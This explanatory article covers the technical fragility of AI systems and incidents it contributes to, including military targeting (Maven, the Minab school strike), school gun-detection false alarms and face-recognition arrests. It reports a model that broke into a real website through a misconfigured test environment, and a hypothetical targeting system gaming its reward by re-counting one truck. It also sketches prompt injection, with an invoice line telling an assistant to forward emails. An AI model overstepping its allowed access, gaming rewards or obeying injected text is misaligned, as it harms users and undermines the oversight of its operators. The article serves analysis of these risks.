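# Technical fragility of AI systems and unexpected security incidents

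## What fragility means and how a model error becomes an incident

In artificial intelligence, *fragility* is the tendency of a system that usually works to fail abruptly when its input changes in a small, unusual or hostile way. It arises because developers train models on labelled examples instead of writing rules for what, say, a gun or a warship looks like. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The model can then be very accurate on inputs that resemble the examples, but it may be wrong on others, often with no outward sign. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called machine learning "powerful in many ways, but profoundly fragile in others".

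Fragility matters for security especially in three settings. Armed forces use models to pick out targets, steer drones and sort intelligence. Police and guards use them to match faces and detect weapons in camera footage. On computer networks, language models write code, read mail and run commands. In each, a wrong output can do damage within minutes, and somebody may have a reason to cause one. An *unplanned incident* is a harmful or potentially harmful event that the system's operator did not intend, whether or not an attacker triggered it. This raises the questions of how much fragility adds to the number of such incidents and whether anyone can put an upper limit on the risk.

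### Brittleness and adversarial vulnerability

*Brittleness* is failure under conditions that differ from those of training or testing, with no attacker involved. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of a vision model that has learned to recognize ships from thousands of images but misses one because the weather has changed. The change in weather is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data developers used for training or testing and the data the system receives in use. Models are brittle partly because they learn associations that hold in their training examples but not elsewhere. Puscas imagines an uncrewed ground vehicle that repeatedly encounters trees next to warehouses, comes to rely on that association, and fails when it reaches a warehouse without trees. Puscas notes that some newer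 systems, including large language models, handle unfamiliar input better, but that this ability creates other safety problems.

*Adversarial vulnerability* is failure on inputs that someone has searched for or built to cause it. In a well-known experiment that Arnold and Toner recount, researchers put a few small stickers on stop signs, and state-of-the-art vision systems failed to recognize the signs. A sign with such stickers is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Attackers can target language models with plain words. *Prompt injection* is text that someone plants in material a language model reads, and that the model follows as if it came from the user. For example, an invoice might contain a line asking the reader to forward the last ten emails, and a model might comply where a clerk would not. Prompt injection is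 a nuisance in a chatbot that only answers, but it is more serious in an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages.

The same system can be vulnerable to both unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) describes target recognition that excels in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage meant to defeat it. The paper points out that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways. A model's failures, however, depend on context and are hard to anticipate, so a prototype can pass its field demonstration and still break on inputs unlike its training data.

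Unlike fog, camouflage is designed to exploit a model's weak spot, so the two may need different remedies. Adding foggy pictures to the training data may well fix the fog problem and do nothing about the camouflage. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of several hundred works on AI governance, finds that better performance under one type of shift does not reliably carry over to others, and that no single accuracy score is enough to determine whether a system will stay reliable in use. *Robustness* is therefore best understood as the degree to which a system keeps working correctly under a stated set of changes to its input, and calling a system robust means little unless those changes are named.

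For attacks, the statement must also cover the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A *threat model* sets out what a tester assumes the attacker knows, wants and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send the model inputs and watch its outputs, or build the attack on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Jiang and colleagues note that white-box attacks are powerful but less realistic against systems already in service.

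Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of either attack attempts or attacked cases in which the system fails as the attacker intended. The two rates can differ widely. An attacker who tries each of a hundred cases ten times, and succeeds once in each, has a success rate of 10% by attempts and 100% by cases.

### Failures with other causes

Many AI failures have little to do with fragility. Arnold and Toner sort failures into three classes, which they credit to DeepMind's safety team, and illustrate each with invented scenarios. In a failure of *robustness*, abnormal or unexpected input makes the system malfunction. For example, an automatic defense system mistakes an odd glare over the Bering Strait for a series of missile launches and fires interceptors at it. In a failure of *specification*, the system pursues a goal subtly different from what its designer or operator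 wanted. For example, power-dispatch software drives turbines past their physical limits to take advantage of high prices during a heat wave, because its algorithm doesn't account for wear and tear. In a failure of *assurance*, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. For example, a tanker's captains have come to trust an excellent vision system and sometimes skip the human lookout. One foggy night the system sounds no alarm, and the ship tears its hull open on debris.

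In these terms, fragility is a robustness problem. The tanker example shows why assurance also matters, since a lookout might have kept the vision system's miss from causing an incident. *Automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, had led to the lookout's removal.

A badly stated goal needs a different fix. Puscas describes a target-recognition system that earns a reward for every military truck it detects, and learns to circle a small area and detect the same truck repeatedly. Better image recognition would not help, because it would only make the system count that truck more reliably.

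Software that works exactly as built can still produce a terrible result if its data is old. On February 28, 2026, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed many children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reported findings that the attack relied on outdated targeting data, and the people who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed humans rather than AI. Making a model robust to fog or stickers would not correct a database that still lists a school as a military site. But Pentagon investigators also named over-reliance on AI, alongside flawed intelligence and old imagery, according to US media accounts relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Some staff at US Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the company Palantir, to flag outdated entries. This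 looks like automation bias combined with outdated data, neither of which is a form of model fragility.

Weak isolation of a system under test is a fault in the model's environment rather than in the model itself. OpenAI (2026) described a hacking exercise in which a misconfigured test environment left internet access open. While competently carrying out the task it was given, a model broke into a real website whose name matched that of the fictional target.

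### Four links from error to incident

A wrong output harms nobody by itself. Something has to act on it, and before that somebody has to let it through. The expected number of incidents over a given period is a product of four terms:

> expected incidents = number of uses × chance of a wrong output × chance that nobody catches it × chance that acting on it does harm

Each probability in the formula is conditional on the earlier links having happened, which is easy to get wrong. The third term is the rate at which checkers miss the errors this model actually makes, and the images that fool the model may also fool people. A second model from the same supplier, installed as a check, could miss nearly all of these errors. This is *correlated failure*, in which several systems or checks fail on the same input because they share data, design or a supplier. When failures are correlated, multiplying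 two error rates as if the checks were independent makes the system look far safer than it is. The formula also counts incidents without weighting them by severity, so an incident that frightens a teenager counts the same as one that brings down an airliner.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. A school district has one thousand cameras, and a model checks an image from each one for guns every second, ten hours a day, every day. That makes 36 million checks a day. Suppose the model reports a nonexistent gun only once in ten million checks, which would be an excellent error rate. The district still gets 3.6 false alarms a day, or about 1,300 a year. Human reviewers look at each alarm and wrongly approve one in a hundred, so about 13 a year reach armed responders. If one in fifty armed responses ends with somebody hurt, the district can expect an injury roughly every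 four years.

If a real weapon appears once a year and the model catches it, there is one true alarm among some 1,300 false ones, so more than 99.9% of alarms are false. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The share of false alarms depends on how rare real weapons are as well as on how good the detector is. For half the alarms to be real, the model could raise only one false alarm a year, which means one error in about 13 billion judgments. The reviewers dismiss most of the false alarms, but 13 of the year's 14 armed responses are still to false ones. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row is also likely to be less alert when a real one comes.

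Baltimore County, Maryland, where police drew guns on a student at Kenwood High School after a false alarm, runs gun-detection software from the company Omnilert on its school cameras. The district counts more than 7,000 of these cameras, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), while the state inspector general counts 9,500, as The Banner reported. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same stream of alerts, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 warranted such a call. Matthews rightly warns that the 1% figure does not mean the software is wrong 99% of the time, since some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved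 a closer look.

Brittleness affects the second term, the error rate. The figure of one in ten million is an average over ordinary days. Suppose that on ten days of the year, low winter sun on wet pavement raises it a hundredfold. Each of those days then produces 360 false alarms, for a total of 3,600, compared with about 1,280 over the rest of the year. Those ten days account for nearly three quarters of the annual total, and a vendor test in June would not have shown this increase. Errors also tend to arrive in bursts. For example, a bicycle frame that the model mistakes for a rifle sets off an alarm every second until someone moves it. Bursts don't change the yearly average, but they make the work of the reviewers on duty much harder.

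The importance of each term depends on the setting. Camera surveillance systems are used so often that even tiny error rates add up. A military system may run far less often, and there the last term can dominate. In a scenario from Puscas, a reconnaissance drone's vision-based navigation fails over cluttered terrain and the drone strays across a tense border, where the neighboring state may take it for a provocation or an attack. The same error over a training range would waste only an afternoon. On computer networks, an agent can finish acting before anyone looks, which pushes the chance that nobody catches the error toward one. Several of the risk factors that Arnold and Toner list also affect these terms. High speed and untrained users make errors less likely to be caught, while tightly coupled systems spread the damage from uncaught errors.

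### Why an attacker breaks the arithmetic

An average error rate is a sum over inputs. Let *p(x)* be how often an input *x* turns up, and let *e(x)* be 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The error rate is then

> average error = Σ p(x) · e(x)

A value of one in ten million means that inputs the model gets wrong turn up rarely, but they may still be easy to find or make. The cameras in the example capture an average of 3.6 such inputs a day by chance.

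An attacker changes *p*, the chance of a wrong output. Someone who finds a pattern that the model reliably takes for a gun, and prints it on a jacket, can bring *p* close to one and cause as many false alarms as they want by walking past cameras. They can send armed officers to a door of their choosing. They can also look for a way to carry a real gun so that the model misses it. The risk now depends on whether any input within the attacker's reach makes the model fail, which an average error rate over ordinary days doesn't measure.

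An attacker also changes the other terms. The reviewers' one-in-a-hundred miss rate came from accidental errors, but an attacker can pick a pattern that also fools people, or flood the reviewers with alarms until they stop looking closely. Failed attempts may do the attacker little harm, so the attacker can keep trying. Since all thousand cameras run the same model, an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest, and at every other customer of the same vendor. Arnold and Toner make this point about self-driving cars, where a flaw in one shared image-recognition algorithm could make any car in the fleet crash.

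A fragile system is not necessarily defenceless, because an attacker still needs a motive, some access and a working method. The threat model states how much of each to assume. But these depend on what people want and how much effort and money an attack takes, so a lack of incidents so far may only mean that nobody has yet thought an attack worthwhile.

### Which evidence bears on which link

Case reports start from an incident at the end of the chain. Every link must have failed at least once for it to happen, and a good report shows how. Case reports seldom give a rate, because nobody counted the uses that went well. Incident counts and surveys try to estimate the product on the left of the formula directly, but they include only what people report. Without the number of uses, a rising count may mean that systems have become worse or that there are more of them.

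Controlled experiments measure how likely a system is to produce a wrong output, often under deliberate attack, and experiments with human participants measure how often people catch the error. War games mostly test the last step, what commanders do with a wrong or ambiguous output, but their evidence is limited because the players know nobody will die.

Two kinds of evidence are used to set an upper limit on a model's error rate. A *certificate* is a proof that a model's output cannot change, or changes only with a stated small probability, for any input change within a stated limit. It holds even against an attacker who stays within that limit. Statistical tests can limit the estimated error rate in ordinary use, but they assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs, and demonstrating a rate as low as one in ten million takes a vast number of trials. System designs mostly reduce the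 risk of incidents without changing the model's error rate, by allowing fewer uses, adding checks that fail for different reasons, or giving the model less power to act.

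## Case reports from armed forces

Armed forces automated parts of their warning and air-defense systems decades before they used machine learning. The first two cases here therefore involve software with hand-written rules, and the later ones involve systems that contain learned models.

### Two false alarms before machine learning

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a ballistic missile. Within minutes it reported four more, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command center near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the system was new and had faults, and the ground radars showed nothing.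 The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like the glow of rocket engines to the satellite's sensors.

The satellite alarm was false, and Petrov's check worked because he used information that did not come from the satellites. The warning system contained no learned model, but it was still brittle. It failed under an unusual alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that its designers had not allowed for. The evidence for this famous story is limited. The Soviet government published no inquiry, and the episode became public only in the 1990s, mostly through the recollections of Petrov and a retired general, Yuri Votintsev. Other officers and systems also stood between the alarm and a launch order, so it is not known whether a different report from Petrov would have started a war.

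The second case is much better documented. In the early hours of March 23, 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry published its findings in 2004. The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by their flight profile, and the Tornado, descending towards its base, matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in what they believed was self-defense, and the board found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

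The board listed several contributing causes. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without its crew noticing, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification mode. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but had given them little practice at recognizing false alarms. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the battery's crew had waited.

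The classification was wrong, and every check on it failed for a different reason. This is about as firmly established as such findings get, because the investigating board could question the people involved and examine the technical evidence. The 2005 report on the Patriot by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, notes that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. With dozens of batteries monitoring the same airspace, Patriots had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, and even a very low error rate could be expected to kill somebody. This is the same base-rate problem as with the school cameras.

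Most of this also applies to learned systems. A learned classifier meets far more harmless objects than hostile ones, its operators learn to trust it, and a backup check can stop working without anyone noticing. But learned systems are harder to repair. The board could read the Patriot's criteria, say that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones, whereas a neural network contains no list of criteria to read. Investigators can reproduce the failure by feeding the network the same radar track, but they may not be able to tell which feature of the track caused it, or which other tracks would do the same.

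### Project Maven and the Barisha strike

Project Maven is the Pentagon program that brought machine learning into American targeting. It began with contractors training computer vision algorithms on large quantities of drone footage to detect people, vehicles and other objects. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the conflict-monitoring group Airwars, dates the first use of the algorithms in Iraq and Syria to December 2017.

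Palantir's Maven Smart System combines such detections with satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports. According to Semafor, staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The platform can suggest targets, help rank them, and work out details from fuel to munitions, while large language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that NATO has also acquired a version. A fault in "Maven" could therefore mean that a vision model misinterpreted an image, that a language model summarized a report incorrectly, or that the platform correctly displayed an incorrect database entry.

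Pentagon data give some idea of how brittle Maven's computer vision has been. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later repeated. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. This is a clear case of distribution shift in a military system, although the figures are at least two years old and newer models may do better. The figures also don't separate missed objects, which let a target such as a missile launcher survive, from false detections, which may lead somebody to bomb a farm truck.

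One night in October 2019, three farm laborers were driving home from an olive press through the Syrian village of Barisha, 300 meters from the ongoing American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was trained on his compound. Maven's software detected the laborers' vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a helicopter attack on it. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were killed, and the third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which is Shabibi's source.

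Nothing in this account suggests that the software made a mistake, since the vehicle it flagged was real. The error was in judging the people inside to be a threat, and public accounts leave out what the commander saw or checked between the detection and the order. Barisha is therefore weak evidence of fragility, but it shows another way a detector can contribute to an incident. By finding things that people would have overlooked, a detector increases the number of times somebody has to decide whether to shoot. Without the detection, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. Shabibi uses strike figures from Somalia to examine whether Maven increased civilian harm overall.

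### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once belonged to a neighboring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to an Amnesty International satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the school's colored walls were visible from space, and its years-old web presence included dozens of photographs of its pupils.

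In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The note never reached commanders because the tool was not connected to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its entry. In Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in the summer of 2026, a US official similarly said that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but the people developing targets did not know about it.

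MIDB, the database at the center of this system, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data were already 10 or 20 years old, as The Decoder reports. Minab was an especially terrible result of this known problem with outdated entries.

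Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew up the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. They still had several chances to catch the error. The Guard complex was probably a "deliberate" target, one that planners select in advance and military lawyers scrutinize. According to Semafor, reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Targeting doctrine also includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called vetting, and it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day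 of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The year before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, stopping its work to update the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

The first missile hit at about 11:20 a.m., while staff were calling parents to collect their children. A second followed less than a minute later, according to a teacher who survived. Airwars (2026), in a record last updated on October 8, counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The group's upper estimate is 168, which Iranian state media reported soon after the strike. The prosecutor of Minab County later put the toll at 156, including an unborn child.

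### What part AI played at Minab

The argument over responsibility first concerned whether AI had mistaken a school for a base. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Semafor that it had not. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab complex was a fixed site on a list that people had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school, or had failed to enter it in the database. Semafor concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have prevented it. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role in selecting the target.

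*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues in The New York Times, reported that a preliminary inquiry had found that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a targeting mistake. Military investigators were still examining whether AI models or data-crunching programs were to blame, according to Times reporting relayed by Futurism.

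In September, Bloomberg reported the conclusions of the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, summarizing Bloomberg's report, lists three causes: outdated intelligence, satellite images not updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. The third may mean that staff expected the Maven Smart System to warn them about outdated entries.

The March and September accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, and both can be true. Semafor's sources said that people wrote the wrong entry and failed to correct it, and nobody has since contradicted them. The September finding seems to concern why nobody caught the error. If staff did expect a warning from Maven, this was an unusual form of automation bias, in which they took the lack of a warning to mean that the system had checked the entry and found nothing wrong, rather than accepting a wrong answer from it.

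Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify and entrench existing failures. The most obvious way it can do this is by speeding up targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target at such a pace. Speed does not fully explain Minab, however, because planners had chosen the complex long before the war, and the wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years when there was no time pressure.

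Old imagery can't be the whole explanation either. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall was up, the colored walls were visible and an analyst had already spotted the change. A careful look at even the old images should have raised doubts. The repeated reviews probably failed because each started from the same database entry, which called the place a military facility. When human reviewers all trust the same label, their failures are correlated, and a second or third review adds almost nothing.

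The initial error at Minab was thus an outdated database entry, which later checks failed to catch. American responsibility for the strike is well supported. Besides the preliminary inquiry, the research group Bellingcat located footage of a Tomahawk hitting the adjacent base, and only the United States, of the parties to the war, has Tomahawks. Several newsrooms with different sources have reported the outdated entry. The over-reliance on AI is less certain because it rests on press accounts of an investigation that nobody outside the government has been able to read. No public account shows that a vision model classified the school as a military building or that Maven proposed it as a target, so Minab is not an established case of model fragility.

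Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. On November 26, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them. The military has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, and President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us."

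### How targeting changed afterwards

After the strike, Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven on dozens of upgrades to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's September reporting. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source material to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

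It is unclear whether Maven could have done any of this in February. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* states that such systems already include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks, and that failing to configure them may breach the laws of war. The September account, however, describes anomaly flagging as new. If Asser is right, someone left a safeguard off or configured it badly. If the feature didn't exist, anyone who counted on it had no such check. The two cases need different remedies, and only the unpublished investigation could establish which applies.

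The open-source material is probably the most valuable change. A school's own website is compiled independently of military databases, so it can expose errors that the earlier reviews missed because their sources shared the same mistakes. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself. If an analyst dismisses a warning or forgets to pass it on, the bad entry remains for the next planner.

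The changes also make the software's fragility matter more than it did in February. A model that helps decide whether a building is civilian is most likely to be wrong about buildings unlike those in its training data. It may recognize a school with bright murals but miss one that meets in a converted warehouse. Staff now have good reason to expect a warning from the system, which could make them less careful when the model misses a protected site. This does not mean the Pentagon was wrong to add the checks, but their value depends on the model's miss rate for protected sites under realistic conditions, which the Pentagon has not published.

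Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. Lewis considers checking the results afterwards more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

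### Secrecy, hindsight and mixed causes

Secrecy limits what anyone can learn from these cases. Maven's role at Barisha became public only after seven years, through a journalist's book. The Pentagon has been more open before. Less than a month after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, it accepted responsibility and described the operation. Outsiders hear mostly about strikes with many victims, or with survivors whom reporters could reach. If a vision model misdirects a missile into an empty field, there are no witnesses and probably no public record.

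Hindsight distorts the cases that become public. Once one knows that the building at Minab was a school, its murals look impossible to miss and the analyst's note looks decisive. But a reviewer in February had that note among thousands of entries, and nobody has counted how many similar notes turned out to be mistaken. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran. One school in 13,500 strikes is at best a lower limit on how often the whole process, human and machine, went badly wrong, because nobody has checked the other targets with anything like the same care.

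These incidents also have several causes. A working transponder, narrower criteria or a crew with more practice at false alarms might have saved the Tornado, so the software's share of the blame cannot be determined. Similar disasters have happened without AI. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Showing that fragility made an incident more likely would require knowing how people with older tools would have performed in the same situation, and case reports almost never provide that comparison.

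Camouflage is, in a broad sense, a deliberate deception of military AI. Matviyuk, one of the Ukrainians whom Air Force Times interviewed about drones, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. But these are missed targets rather than accidents, and camouflage is much older than targeting algorithms. No one has publicly confirmed that an adversarial example caused a military accident. Nor has anyone publicly established that a learned model's error caused an autonomous drone or boat accident in 2025 or 2026.

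This absence is only weak reassurance. An attacker who had found a reliable way to fool an enemy's targeting software would want to keep it secret, and the victim might not notice or might classify the discovery. To prove an attack, investigators would also need unusually good records, showing the exact sensor data the model received and which version was running. They would then have to rerun the model without the suspicious pattern to see whether the output changed. The public record on Barisha and Minab contains none of this evidence.

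## Case reports from schools, policing and computer networks

Civilian cases usually leave better records than military ones. School districts answer to inspectors, wrongful arrests end up in court, and technology companies often publish accounts of what went wrong because their customers demand them. The people who write these records may be defending a lawsuit or a reputation, but readers can at least see which check failed.

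### The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three teammates were outside Kenwood High School, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert's software flagged a possible gun in an image of Allen from a school camera. The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

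- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, the officer calls the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

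According to the students' complaint, police arrived with guns drawn, ordered all four teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon. Allen told a local television station he had wondered whether he was about to die, as Tsui and Sottile reported in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*.

Two groups of people had checked the image by then. Omnilert's own monitoring team looked first, thought it showed a gun and forwarded it within seconds, a company spokesman told The Banner. The district's reviewers, who also received a short video, recognized the mistake within two minutes. A cancellation went out by text message, but the principal noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds, according to The Banner. The state's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the link in the original alert and was enlarging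 the image on a phone, which could have made the new message easy to overlook.

Fifteen people received the Omnilert notification, ten of them in the police department. Sending alerts so widely can make a mistaken response more likely, because each recipient who can call the police directly can bypass any reviewer whose approval is required. If each of fifteen recipients independently had a 1% chance of missing a cancellation and calling for help, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%.

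Charles County, Maryland, also installed Omnilert in 2023 but sends alerts only to its security team. The district's safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that principals are not security experts and that the district had had no false positives. The comparison is at most suggestive, because Charles County has far fewer students and its count of false positives depends on how it classifies the toy guns its team sometimes finds.

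Omnilert expressed regret but maintained that "the process functioned as intended", because the software is supposed to flag possible threats for people to verify. A designer may reasonably accept false alarms and let people dismiss them, because a detector that flagged only clear cases would miss real guns. But Omnilert's own reviewers, who were part of that process, approved the image. If false alarms are a normal part of the design, the customer also needs a dependable way to cancel them. The inspector general could not confirm that Baltimore County's administrators had attended the initial training, because the district supplied no attendance logs.

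The reason the software failed is less clear. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the coloring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near the hip or pocket. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the students allege in their complaint that the software gave a confidence score of 90%. Because of the base-rate problem, such a score doesn't mean there was a 90% chance of a real gun.

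The alert came about 40 minutes after sunset, so poor light may have contributed, which would make this a case of brittleness. The AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 1250* under "lack of capability or robustness", but a machine assigned that category. A better test would be to rerun the model on the same frame with the lighting or the hand position changed. It would also help to know how easily people could identify the object in the image. The company's spokesman said it still looked like a gun to most people, but when police showed Allen the image, he thought it looked like a bag of chips.

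Allen's family suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race or gender. But a model that never receives race as an input can still make more errors for some groups than others. Checking this would require comparing false alerts across groups.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. They accuse officials of having "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols", Griffith (2026) reported in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*. The students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law add in a case summary, *Omnilert Litigation*, that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the officer forwarded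 it to the police. No court has tested these allegations. The students want the software banned from county schools until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

### Another school alert and a false face match

On November 7, 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, Omnilert flagged a weapon at Parkville High School in the same county. Officers arrived around 5 p.m., moved students to a safe place and searched the building, according to *AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun*. They found no threat. The principal described the sweep as a precaution. It is unclear what the software mistook for a weapon. District staff had held a safety update meeting two days earlier, but training people to respond to alerts doesn't change how often the model raises false ones.

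The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit began with a different kind of model error. In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store. The store's camera recorded him in dim light, wearing a cap, and he never looked straight at the lens. A state police analyst ran a still from the video through face-recognition software, which compares a face with those in a database and lists similar ones in ranked order. An old driver's license photograph of Williams was only ninth on the list, but it became the investigative lead.

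Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor for the store, who had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. She picked Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him on his front lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The lineup that seemed to confirm the match was hardly independent evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then had to say which of six people most resembled that man. Errors in the two steps are correlated, because an innocent person who looks enough like the thief for the software to select him is also likely to be picked by a witness, especially one working from the same poor image. An alibi, phone records or a fingerprint would have been a much better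 check.

A dark, angled image is a plausible case of distribution shift, since face recognition works much better on well-lit frontal photographs. But if the culprit isn't in the database, a search can return only innocent people, however good the model is. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams dealt mainly with how police use the results. It bars them from arresting anyone based on a face-recognition match alone, and from conducting a photo lineup after a match unless other evidence links the person to the crime.

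### EchoLeak and text from strangers

Nobody was trying to fool the model in the school and police cases. Attackers can try this more easily on computer networks, where a language model may read text that anybody can send it. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats.

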